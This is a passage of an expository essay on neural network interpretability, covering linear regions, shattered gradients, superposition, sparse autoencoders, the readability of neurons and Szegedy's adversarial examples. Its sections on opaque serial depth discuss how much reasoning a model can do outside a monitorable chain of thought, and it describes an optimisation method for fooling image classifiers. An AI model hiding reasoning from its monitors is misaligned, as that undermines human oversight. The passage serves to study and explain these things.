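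For explaining one output, the distance to the nearest boundary is more useful than the total. The distance to a unit's boundary is the gap between its weighted sum and its threshold, divided by how steeply the sum changes with the input. At (0.5, 0.3) in the exclusive-or network, h₂ is 0.2 short of its threshold and the steepness is √2, so the nearest boundary is about 0.14 away. In the MNIST networks, Hanin and Rolnick found average distances between 0.4 and 1.5 divided by the number of units. For 200 units, that is 0.002 to 0.0075, which is very little if pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1.

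Crossing a boundary doesn't always change the explanation much, though. In the exclusive-or network, crossing one reverses the slope because one of only two units switches on. If one of 200 units switches on, the slopes may barely change. The number of regions measures how often a local explanation changes, but not by how much.

### Slopes that resemble noise

The amount of change depends on how similar the slopes are at different inputs. The list of slopes of the output with respect to each input is a gradient, like the list of slopes of the loss used in training. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They measured the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

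With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually, so its value at one input was a fair guide to its value at the next. With 24 layers, the slope resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to its neighbours. Balduzzi and colleagues call such gradients shattered.

They traced the effect to the routes through the network. The slope at an input is a sum over every route from input to output that passes only through active units, and each route contributes the product of the weights along it. Suppose that half the units in each layer are active for any given input, and a quarter are active for both of two inputs. Then only half of the units that are active for the first input are also active for the second. A route counts for both inputs only if all its units do, so the shared fraction halves with every layer. The weights on different routes are random and unrelated, so only shared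 routes make the two slopes similar. After L layers, the correlation between them is:

correlation = 1 / 2^L

That is about one in a thousand after ten layers and less than one in ten million after 24. The assumption about shared units holds only on average, and two nearly identical inputs will share more units.

Later designs reduce the problem. In a residual network, or resnet, skip connections add a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes only a correction. Skip connections alone slow the decline to (3/4)^L, which leaves a correlation of only about 0.001 after 24 layers. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples, slows it much further, to roughly 1/√L. For a 100-layer resnet with batch normalisation, Balduzzi and colleagues calculated a typical correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if each layer's correction is also scaled down to a tenth.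 In a plain network of that depth, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero.

A network with these smoother gradients also starts out closer to a linear one if the corrections are small, because each layer then does little more than pass its input along. Balduzzi and colleagues made the network fully linear at the start with an initialisation they call "looks linear". It pairs ReLU units so that their nonlinearities cancel, using the fact that ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. The network computes a linear function until training breaks this cancellation. With this initialisation, they could train networks of about 200 layers without skip connections.

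This analysis covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. They were studying why very deep networks are hard to train and did not test explanations. Their results are a reason to distrust a single slope in a deep plain network, but they don't establish that the slopes of a trained resnet are noise. Establishing that would require tests of trained networks and their saliency maps.

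### Long computations between readable points

Depth also lets a network build each result on earlier ones without putting the intermediate results into a form people can read. Language models partly avoid this by writing text, called a chain of thought, as they work towards an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that in a transformer, any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps must pass through this text. Within one pass through the network, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To send a result back to an early layer, the model must write a token and then read it.

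Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a measure. They break a computation down into elementary steps, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to one number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps between points that count as readable. Steps that can happen side by side count once. For a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units and one output, the calculation goes:

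- The first layer multiplies the input by the weights and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
- The second layer multiplies, adds four products in two rounds of pairs and applies ReLU, which takes 4 steps.
- The output multiplies and adds four products in two rounds, which takes 3 steps.

The total is 9. Strictly, the measure uses the shortest equivalent computation of reasonable size, but people usually can't find it, so published figures are upper bounds. Because the shortest computation is what counts, extra layers can add depth only if the network is nonlinear. The bank's million-parameter linear network has a depth of only 6, one step to multiply and five to add, and a thousand more linear layers would not increase it.

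Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the depth of Google's Gemma 3 models, ranging from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. The number of parameters rises 27-fold but the bound only 2.6-fold, so a much larger model need not do much more unreadable work in sequence. A model that fed its internal activations back into itself, instead of writing tokens, would multiply its depth by the number of rounds. If a model had an unreadable memory that persisted between conversations, its depth would have no limit.

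The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) applied the measure to a model that drafts a whole block of tokens and revises it repeatedly. Between revisions, the model passes on both the draft and a set of numerical vectors.

| Model | Opaque serial depth (upper bound) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 13,750 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
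| DiffusionGemma, if people can read the intermediate states | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they cannot | 608,016 |

DiffusionGemma is built on Gemma 4 26B A4B, and its depth is either 1.1 or 28.6 times that model's. The higher figure assumes 48 revisions, although DiffusionGemma normally uses 12 to 16. To find out which figure is fairer, Engels and colleagues cut the vectors down to the eight most probable tokens at each position, and the model did just as well on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Most of the tokens with a probability above 0.03 were guesses at the final text or close to it. These results support the lower figure for this model, but they warn that different training could make such vectors much harder to read.

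In the table, Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture of experts, has a much higher upper bound on depth than the larger, dense Gemma 4 31B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had inferred that mixtures of experts are probably shallower than dense models, because they calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, far below the depths of dense Gemma 3 models. These figures are only upper bounds, and the models differ in other ways, so it is still unclear whether mixtures of experts are shallower.

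*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter rule for what counts as readable. A model's text qualifies if the model learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and if developers have not since added new kinds of output or changed what the tokens encode. By this rule, opaque serial depth in openly published models mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's frontier models "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Developers can apply the rule before training a model, but it counts a chain of thought as readable even if later training has turned it into gibberish.

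Even a correct figure measures how much unreadable reasoning a model could do, not how much it does. Readable stopping points are also only snapshots, and Engels and colleagues found that the process leading from one snapshot to the next was harder to understand than the snapshots themselves for DiffusionGemma, because every token in the draft can change at every revision.

The definition also has a gap, because it treats a function of a single number as one step even if the function has many pieces. The ten chained copies of the exclusive-or network depend only on x₁ + x₂, so they count as two steps, one addition and one function with 1,024 pieces. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that there may be such problems, and suggest that for practical decisions experts should consider only circuits they judge natural.

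### Whether nonlinearity is enough to make a model opaque

Some philosophers deny that nonlinearity alone makes a model opaque. The test of adding one property to a transparent model supports them, because small decision trees are nonlinear yet easy to understand. For example, the earlier tree for red cylinders and blue boxes computes exclusive-or with the answers reversed, which is a nonlinear function. A single ReLU is also easy to understand, since it works like an income tax that starts above a threshold.

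These philosophers also chain two such rules to show that the combination is still easy to follow:

- If x is above 30, f = 3x + 4. Otherwise f = x.
- If f is above 15, g = 4f + 3. Otherwise g = x.

The result is x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. This is easy to follow, but it isn't a chain of ReLUs. The output of a ReLU network never jumps, but g jumps from 15 to 63 as x passes 15, and from 123 to 379 as x passes 30. The mistake barely affects the argument, because the exclusive-or network is a ReLU network and its behaviour also fits into three lines.

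They also cite work by Ba and Caruana as evidence that simple linear networks can closely approximate deep ones, but this argument is weaker. According to Hanin and Rolnick, Ba and Caruana found that shallow networks can often learn to imitate deep ones. A shallow network still has a layer of nonlinear units, so this finding suggests that depth is sometimes unnecessary but doesn't support the claim about linear networks.

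Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* distinguishes fathomable models from intelligible ones. A model is fathomable if "a person can contemplate the entire model at once", which requires it to be both small and linear. It is intelligible if a person can inspect it part by part, and a linear model remains intelligible however large it grows. Deep networks are neither fathomable nor intelligible. Zerilli argues that a large linear model is obscure only because human attention and memory are limited, whereas in a neural network it is practically impossible to disentangle how the many inputs interact.

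This fails as a rule about linearity, because it would make the tree for red cylinders unintelligible. Zerilli also classifies random forests and boosted decision trees as intelligible, although they are nonlinear and combine many trees. Critics add that a neural network can be translated into a decision tree in which each split depends on whether one unit is active. If trees are intelligible and networks are not, the difference must be size.

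But Zerilli is right that interactions cause a kind of difficulty that size alone does not. In a large linear model, subtotals are exact, as with the film reviews, and the weights behind them hold for every case. A path through a small decision tree applies only to some cases, but its conditions, such as "red and a cylinder", show exactly which ones. A list of slopes is exact only within a region, and it doesn't show where that region ends.

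Someone could add the missing limits, since a region is the set of inputs that satisfy one condition per unit. For the middle region of the exclusive-or network, the limits are simply that x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 1. The digit reader has 200 conditions, each comparing a weighted sum of up to 784 pixels with a threshold. Written out in full, they take 157,000 numbers to explain one answer from a network with 89,610 parameters. Some of the conditions will be redundant, but the list would have to be far shorter before a person could use it.

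Nonlinearity makes a network hard to explain mainly when the network is also large, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to when it becomes unmanageable. The bank's linear network has a million parameters and reduces to 21 numbers, while 20 ReLU units in a chain can produce 1,024 linear pieces. Even that chain has a short description, because it repeats one fold ten times. A trained network may have no such pattern, and ARC's researchers did not find a complete description even of their 432-parameter network.

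Nonlinearity limits how far an explanation extends, but a rerun like the one with the eyebrows is still accurate. If the bank raises a rejected applicant's income and runs the network again, the new score correctly shows how the network treats the changed application, however many boundaries lie between it and the original. The result holds only for that applicant and that income, so any other case needs its own rerun.

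## Whether hidden units have meanings that people can read

The exclusive-or network is easy to explain partly because its two hidden units have meanings. On inputs of 0 and 1, h₁ counts how many inputs are on, and h₂ is active only if both are. These meanings make it easy to see why h₁ − 2h₂ equals 1 when exactly one input is on. If the hidden units of a large network also stood for things people recognise, such as wheels or the name "John", an explanation could mention those things instead of pixels and weights. Lipton calls this kind of transparency decomposability. Researchers long doubted that large networks have it, but in late 2026 several groups argued that they mostly do.

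### Single units and random directions

The paper that named adversarial examples begins with a less famous finding about hidden units. Researchers at the time often interpreted a unit by looking for what the images that activated it most had in common. If all the images showed a digit with a round stroke at the bottom, the unit presumably detected such strokes. Szegedy and colleagues asked whether this method would give equally sensible results for something nobody expects to have a meaning.

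They compared units with random directions. A direction is a weighted combination of all the units in a layer. Suppose a layer of three units has activations of 3, 0 and 2 on some image. The third unit gives this image a score of 2. A direction with weights of 0.5, −0.7 and 0.5 gives it a score of 0.5 × 3 − 0.7 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5. If φᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i on image x, the two scores are:

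score for unit i = φᵢ(x)

score for direction v = v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + … + vₙφₙ(x)

Szegedy and colleagues picked the weights v at random, scored images that the network had not trained on, and looked at those with the highest scores. In a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the top images for one unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for another shared a diagonal straight stroke. The top images for random directions also had features in common, such as a loop at the lower left or a round stroke at the top. They found the same with photographs and AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time.

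"Intriguing properties of neural networks" suggests that single units are no more useful for inspecting a layer than random combinations of its units, and that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations. It points to a similar result for word vectors, the lists of numbers that some language programs use to represent words. Rotating all the word vectors together leaves their relations unchanged, so no single number is likely to mean anything on its own.

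The comparison with word vectors only partly fits a hidden layer. The next layer can use any weighted combination of units as easily as a single unit, which supports the inference. But the activation function works on one unit at a time. If two units have weighted sums of 1 and −1, ReLU gives 1 and 0. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first makes the sums about 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The result therefore depends on which combinations are the units, and this is at least some reason to expect a network to treat units differently from other directions.

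The experiment is also weak evidence. Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye whether a row of images had something in common, and a person can find a description for many rows after seeing them. They described one unit as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", although nearly all of its top images were simply 2s. Similar images also tend to produce similar activations across a whole layer, so the top images for almost any direction will resemble each other. Each row showed only about ten images out of thousands, which, as Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged, doesn't show how a unit behaves on the rest. A unit and a random direction could have equally coherent top images and still differ greatly in how coherent their other responses are.

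A later study of AlexNet, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, used numerical measures to compare units with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Explanations based on units reflected the network's function less completely and were harder for people to understand. This suggests that well-chosen directions can be better than units, though it doesn't show that random directions are as good.

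### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons seemed to have clear meanings, but others, which researchers call polysemantic, responded to unrelated things. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described the most famous example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. When this neuron is active, an observer knows only that the image may contain a cat or a car. An explanation that combines many such neurons soon becomes useless.

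The leading explanation was superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) contrasts real networks with an ideal image classifier in which each neuron responds to one visual feature, such as the colour red. A network with more features to represent than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. According to the superposition hypothesis, it instead represents each feature as its own direction in the space of neuron activations, and these directions overlap.

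A small case shows how this works and what it costs. Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations can be positive or negative, and must represent three features, A, B and C. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, the network adds their directions. A later unit recovers a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching component of that feature's direction and adding the results.

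| Features present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reading should be 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and any error is called interference. If only one feature is present, the errors are all negative, and a ReLU removes them. If A and B are both present, each has a reading of 0.5, and if all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is 0. Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If they occur independently, two or more are present in only about one in 3,400 inputs when each is present in 1% of inputs, but in half of all inputs when each is present half the time.

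Each unit in this example is polysemantic. The first unit's activation rises for A and falls for both B and C, though these may have nothing in common. Features can overlap much less in larger layers, because a space with thousands of dimensions has far more almost perpendicular directions than dimensions. A network could then combine features in many ways that work about equally well, so which features share a neuron would be nearly arbitrary.

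Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, but superposition is only one possible cause of them, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Superposition means that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Two units can be polysemantic without it. If one unit's activation is A + B and the other's is A − B, both respond to two features, but there are only two features in two dimensions. Adding the activations and halving the result gives exactly A, without interference from B.

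### Sparse autoencoders and a dead salmon

If features are in superposition, researchers have to find their directions before they can read the network. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second model that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a short list of features from a large dictionary. If a is the list of activations, a simple version computes:

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

a′ = W₂f + b₂

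loss = (squared distance between a and a′) + λ × (sum of all the entries of f)

Here f holds the strength of each feature in the dictionary, which has more features than the layer has units, and a′ is the reconstruction of the activations from f. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second part grows with the strength of every active feature, so training favours descriptions that use only a few, and λ sets the weight of this part. For the two-unit layer, a successful sparse autoencoder would have A, B and C in its dictionary and would rewrite the activations (1, 0) as "A at strength 1". People then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

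These features are often much easier to label than neurons. But studying them means studying an approximation of the network, and errors in it can make an explanation unfaithful. It is also unclear whether a readable feature reveals anything about what the network learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the situation to a well-known false result in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown, because it tested a great many spots without correcting for those that would appear to respond by chance.

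A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so it has no concepts to discover. Yet Méloux and colleagues cite 2025 work by Heap and others in which sparse autoencoders produced plausible features from randomly initialised networks. They list similar results for other methods, including attribution.

One likely reason is that the patterns are already in the data. Two recipes share many words, so even a random network gives them similar activations. A sparse autoencoder can group those activations into a feature that a person would label "cooking". The label would accurately describe the texts, but not anything the network had learned to do with them.

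The features found in trained networks may still be real, but the fact that a feature is easy to label is poor evidence that the network uses it. Méloux and colleagues propose that researchers test each explanation against explicit alternatives, as medical researchers test a drug against a placebo. Szegedy and colleagues used random directions as an early control of this kind. Any claim that neurons are readable also needs a control, because the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron in a random network will also resemble each other.

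### The case that neurons were readable all along

Early attempts to measure how many neurons people could understand gave very low scores. Cammarata recalls two from 2023. A project he had started at OpenAI used language models to explain neurons, and by its most generous measure only about 1.7% were interpretable. In an Anthropic study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of a possible 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

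By October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped to make the case for superposition, had changed his mind. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues at Goodfire estimate that about 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation) have one main role, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related roles, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Neurons in many current language models can be positive or negative, and the two signs have opposite effects on later layers, so it makes sense to describe them separately.

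He also thinks that he and others misread the two most influential examples in InceptionV1. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, he now believes the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have. If so, the neuron detects a single feature rather than two unrelated ones.

The other example was a circuit, a group of connected neurons, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. In 2019 Cammarata and Olah took this to be superposition, with the network storing the car in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers the car from that combination, which would mean the network is not storing it there. He attributes the pattern to ordinary generalisation, and he knows of no other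 published circuit of this kind.

InceptionV1's last layer had seemed especially hard to interpret, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the weak tools of the time and design flaws that made the later layers overflow. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, using ordinary design improvements that came later, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. This should not have happened if a shortage of neurons had forced the network to mix unrelated features, because the retrained model has no more neurons than the original.

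He proposes that most of the neurons that still look polysemantic result from what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron starts to respond to cases close to those it already detects, and then to cases close to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think that it detected two unrelated things. Under superposition, the grouping would be arbitrary and would have no such history.

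The figures of 1.7% and 90% don't show a rise, because the studies used different models, tools and definitions. Counting poles also raises the score, since a neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative counts as two clean poles. Cammarata stresses that the result depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation must be for an auditor to ignore it. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* but weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He regards the overall score as a rough indication and included it partly because early readers wanted a number.

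A more basic worry about rereading examples in this way is that a determined observer can find something in common between almost any two things, including cats and cars. "It detects a V shape" is a better description than "it detects cats and cars" only if it predicts the neuron's responses better. For instance, the neuron should respond to a V drawn on a blank page and ignore a cat whose ears are out of view. For language models, inneratom-ai, the group that measured how many neurons each token needs, has announced a labelling study to test the 90% estimate, but had not published results by the end of November 2026.

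### Descriptions that make predictions

The companion paper by Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues tests descriptions by checking their predictions. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model in which most weak activations turned out to be dispensable. The researchers first asked how many functions a neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drive it each time it activates and which later neurons use its output, rather than only comparing the texts that activate it. They then grouped activations with similar connections into what they call modes.

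Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but say that the modes are few and that their methods can tell them apart.

This definition has an advantage over judging texts by eye, because two texts that look unrelated may involve the same computation. But a neuron can have one mode by this measure and still respond to things that a person would never group together.

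Besides the detection test described earlier, in which a judge model was right 95% of the time, the AI agents' descriptions of neurons had to pass two harder tests:

- *Simulation.* The researchers silenced a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description, token by token. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could possibly undo. If silencing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and a perfect replacement could recover 0.008 of that, the guessed values would recover about 0.006.
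- *Writing new text.* Given the description, a model wrote text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The writing test is the most convincing of the three. A description that only summarised some top examples probably wouldn't lead to text that activates the neuron more strongly than all of them. The detection test is easier than it sounds, because random text is usually about something else. A judge could tell passages about Colorado from random ones without knowing whether the neuron also responds to Utah. And if a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 10,000, a judge that is wrong 5% of the time would pick out about 500 wrong passages for every right one.

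All three tests concentrate on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is among its highest 3% or lowest 3%, so a description that covers only those cases covers most of what the neuron does. Szegedy and colleagues had no such reason for looking only at top images.

They also compared neurons with random directions, the control that the 2013 work calls for. This comparison would show that neurons are special only if random directions had more modes than neurons, or modes that are harder to describe. If random directions did equally well, the results would show that a trained layer is full of meaning, but not that the meaning is organized by individual neuron. The headline figures of 95% and 73% are for neurons alone, so they can't show whether neurons are special.

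testingthewaters raises a different doubt. People want explanations above all for unexpected behaviour, and descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail on unusual text. The post suggests trying gibberish, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, and prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. It also proposes a simple standard, that an explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

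Like Goodfire, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, meaning that explaining a computation takes no more neurons than features. They used this to trace circuits directly in neurons. If the two are equally sparse, sparse autoencoders lose one of their main advantages, and neurons have the benefit of being parts of the actual network.

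### What a neuron adds

Most studies of neurons look at what activates them, but Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows programme, looked at what neurons contribute. In a transformer, each token has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. Whatever activates an MLP neuron, it always adds the same list of numbers, its output vector, multiplied by its current activation, which can be negative.

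One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributes the token "John" both in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by the topics of these prompts, the neuron looks clearly polysemantic. An automated description of what activates it doesn't mention the name "John".

With this approach, Shone and Dunlap answer three common objections to studying neurons:

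- *Neurons respond to unrelated inputs.* They often do, but in the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once no more than about 1% of the time.
- *Layers represent the same concept differently.* Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning in most of them.
- *Facts are spread over many neurons.* This is usually true, but as described earlier, the neurons involved generally have to do with the fact.

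The answer to the first objection covers only the concepts that a neuron contributes at the same moment, so a neuron can still serve many unrelated facts, as the neuron for "John" does. Someone who knows that neuron's output vector can say that the neuron made the model more likely to answer "John", but not whether the reason was the Gospel or the software. They also need to know what activated the neuron to tell which it was.

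### Where superposition may remain

Superposition could be real even if most neurons are readable. Linsefors expects something like it in the residual stream of a typical transformer but not in its MLP neurons, at least if the model is well trained and close to its full capacity. One argument is that the residual stream needs compression much more. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers), which all write to a residual stream of only 4,096 numbers, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular.

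Another argument is that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. Two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. Suppose a unit reads one direction while 100 neurons write equally strongly in unrelated directions. Their contributions partly cancel out, and typically add up to about √100/64, or 0.16, times the signal the unit detects. With 10,000 such neurons, the noise is about 1.6 times the signal. Linsefors doubts that correcting such errors at every step would be worthwhile for a network.

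These arguments are mostly theoretical, and not everyone accepts the conclusion about neurons. In August 2026, Turner and colleagues still assumed that a neuron contributes to several features and that its contribution depends on context. But the problem they study, large connections between parts that are never active together, would remain even if that assumption were wrong, because someone could know what two neurons mean and still draw a false conclusion about how they work together.

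Directions in the residual stream may also lack fixed meanings. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found exceptions in ordinary language models to the common assumptions that adding more of a direction makes the model express more of the same concept, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. Hewitt trained a single steering vector, a list of numbers added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It made the model do a different task, such as writing in a negative tone, at each of four strengths. Hewitt also made two vectors that each produced one behaviour but produced an unrelated third when added together.

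Hewitt designed these vectors to have different effects at different strengths, so they don't show that the directions a model uses by itself do the same. Hewitt replies that nobody has clearly explained which directions are natural. Until someone does, it is unsafe to assume that a direction with a convincing label has the same effect at every strength. This affects sparse autoencoders most, since their features are directions, but a neuron's output vector is a direction too, so the neuron's effect at a moderate activation may not predict its effect at an extreme one.

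### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports divided reactions to Cammarata's essay. One researcher called it the most important AI paper of the year, but three others were sceptical. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch and says it makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture of interpretability much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote *AlgZoo*, says that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

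Potts's objection was stronger in October than it is now, because Tigges and colleagues have since published experiments on one model. Hilton's figure and the 90% estimate measure different things, although they seem to contradict each other. Cammarata counts neurons whose main job someone can describe, while Hilton is talking about how much of a model's inner workings people understand. A list of what neurons respond to, however long, doesn't meet the demanding standard of *AlgZoo*.

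Even a small share of unreadable neurons can matter when a behaviour depends on many neurons. Suppose a behaviour depends on 100 neurons, and each has a 90% chance of having one main function, independently of the others. About ten will lack a single main function, and the chance that all 100 have one is about 1 in 38,000. An explanation that leaves out those ten might still be good if they have little influence, but nobody can know that without checking what they do.

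Even if every neuron's meaning were known, explaining the network would also require knowing how the neurons combine. In the exclusive-or network, knowing what h₁ and h₂ mean isn't enough to tell whether the output is 1 for exactly one active input or for at least one, because that depends on the output weights. With weights of 1 and −2, the network computes exclusive-or, and with weights of 1 and −1 the same two hidden units compute ordinary "or". In a language model, thousands of neurons contribute to each token, along with attention layers that have no neurons of this kind. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, and rejects the idea that readable neurons are a full solution.

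Some practical tasks don't require a full account. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them by what activates them and what they contribute, without any further training. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as vectors from trained methods. So the neurons' labels capture something that the model uses.

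The same study comes closer to explaining a behaviour. Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then test it with questions on the subject. A low score alone doesn't show whether the knowledge is gone or the model has stopped using it. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after this treatment and found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

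## What Szegedy and colleagues found about tiny changes to images

After comparing hidden units with random directions, Szegedy and colleagues showed that networks that classify ordinary photographs well can fail on images that a person can't tell apart from those photographs. This second finding made their paper famous. In 2024 it was runner-up for the first test-of-time award at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, according to NYU's *Runner up for test-of-time award at ICLR '24*. ICLR credits the paper with helping to start research on fooling networks and on making them harder to fool.

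### The assumption that similar images get the same label

An image classifier should recognise a car from an angle that was missing from its training images, even though the pixels differ greatly from those of the views it trained on. It should also give the same answer for two images whose pixels are almost identical. Researchers had suggested that a network's many layers account for the first kind of generalisation, and they assumed that networks were capable of the second.

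The second expectation is the smoothness assumption. If a network classifies an image x correctly, it should also give the correct label a high probability for every image x + r where the change r is shorter than some small distance ε. This is plausible, because a change too small to see doesn't turn a car into something else. But the assumption is of no practical use if ε is far smaller than any change a person would notice.

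### How the search works

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a network give a particular wrong label, l:

minimise ‖r‖₂

subject to f(x + r) = l

and every value in x + r lies between 0 and 1

Here f gives the network's label for an image, and r lists the change to each pixel value. The length of r, ‖r‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The last condition keeps the changed image valid.

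Finding the exact answer is hard in general, so they replaced the strict demand for label l with a penalty:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is the same measure used in training, but with the wrong label, l, in place of the right one, so it is small when the network is confident in l. The search keeps the network's parameters fixed and uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, to adjust the pixels based on the slopes of the loss.

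The number c sets how heavily the search penalizes large changes. If c is close to zero, the search produces the wrong label with a needlessly large change, but if c is too high, the search hardly alters the image and the label stays correct. Szegedy and colleagues therefore tried different values. They describe looking for the smallest c that works, but a higher c makes the change smaller, so the most useful value is the largest one that still produces the wrong label.

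The search is approximate, so an even smaller change than the one it finds might work. It also needs the slopes, so whoever runs it must have access to the network's parameters.

### Ostriches and unreadable digits

To compare images of different sizes, Szegedy and colleagues measured the typical change per pixel value:

distortion = √(sum of the squared changes / number of pixel values)

If every value changes by 0.01, for example, the distortion is 0.01.

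Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and, for every one, found a change that made it answer "ostrich". The average distortion across 64 images was 0.0065, or about 1.7 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. They selected the printed examples at random and had to magnify the changes tenfold to make them visible. They also fooled a car detector built on a network with about a billion parameters, which had learned from 10 million YouTube images. For every network they studied, they found such a change for every image they tried.

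Szegedy and colleagues compared models more systematically on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The last column of the table below gives the average distortion that reduced each model's accuracy on its training images to 0%. Weight decay is a penalty on large weights during training.

| Model | Error on unaltered test images | Distortion for 0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 0.062 |
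| Linear, medium weight decay | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, strong weight decay | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| One layer of 400 units, from an autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The two networks with two hidden layers classified every training image correctly, but a distortion of about 0.06 was enough to make them misclassify all of those images. The most accurate linear model, which had no hidden units, required about the same distortion. Strong weight decay more than doubled the distortion required for a linear model, but that model misclassified one in five undistorted digits.

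Random changes do much less damage. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, a distortion about 16 times as large as their search needed to cause errors. The digits became hard for people to read, but 51% of the classifications were still correct. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the network with 100 units per layer misclassified only 5% of images. So these networks tolerate large changes in most directions, even though tiny changes in a few directions make them fail.
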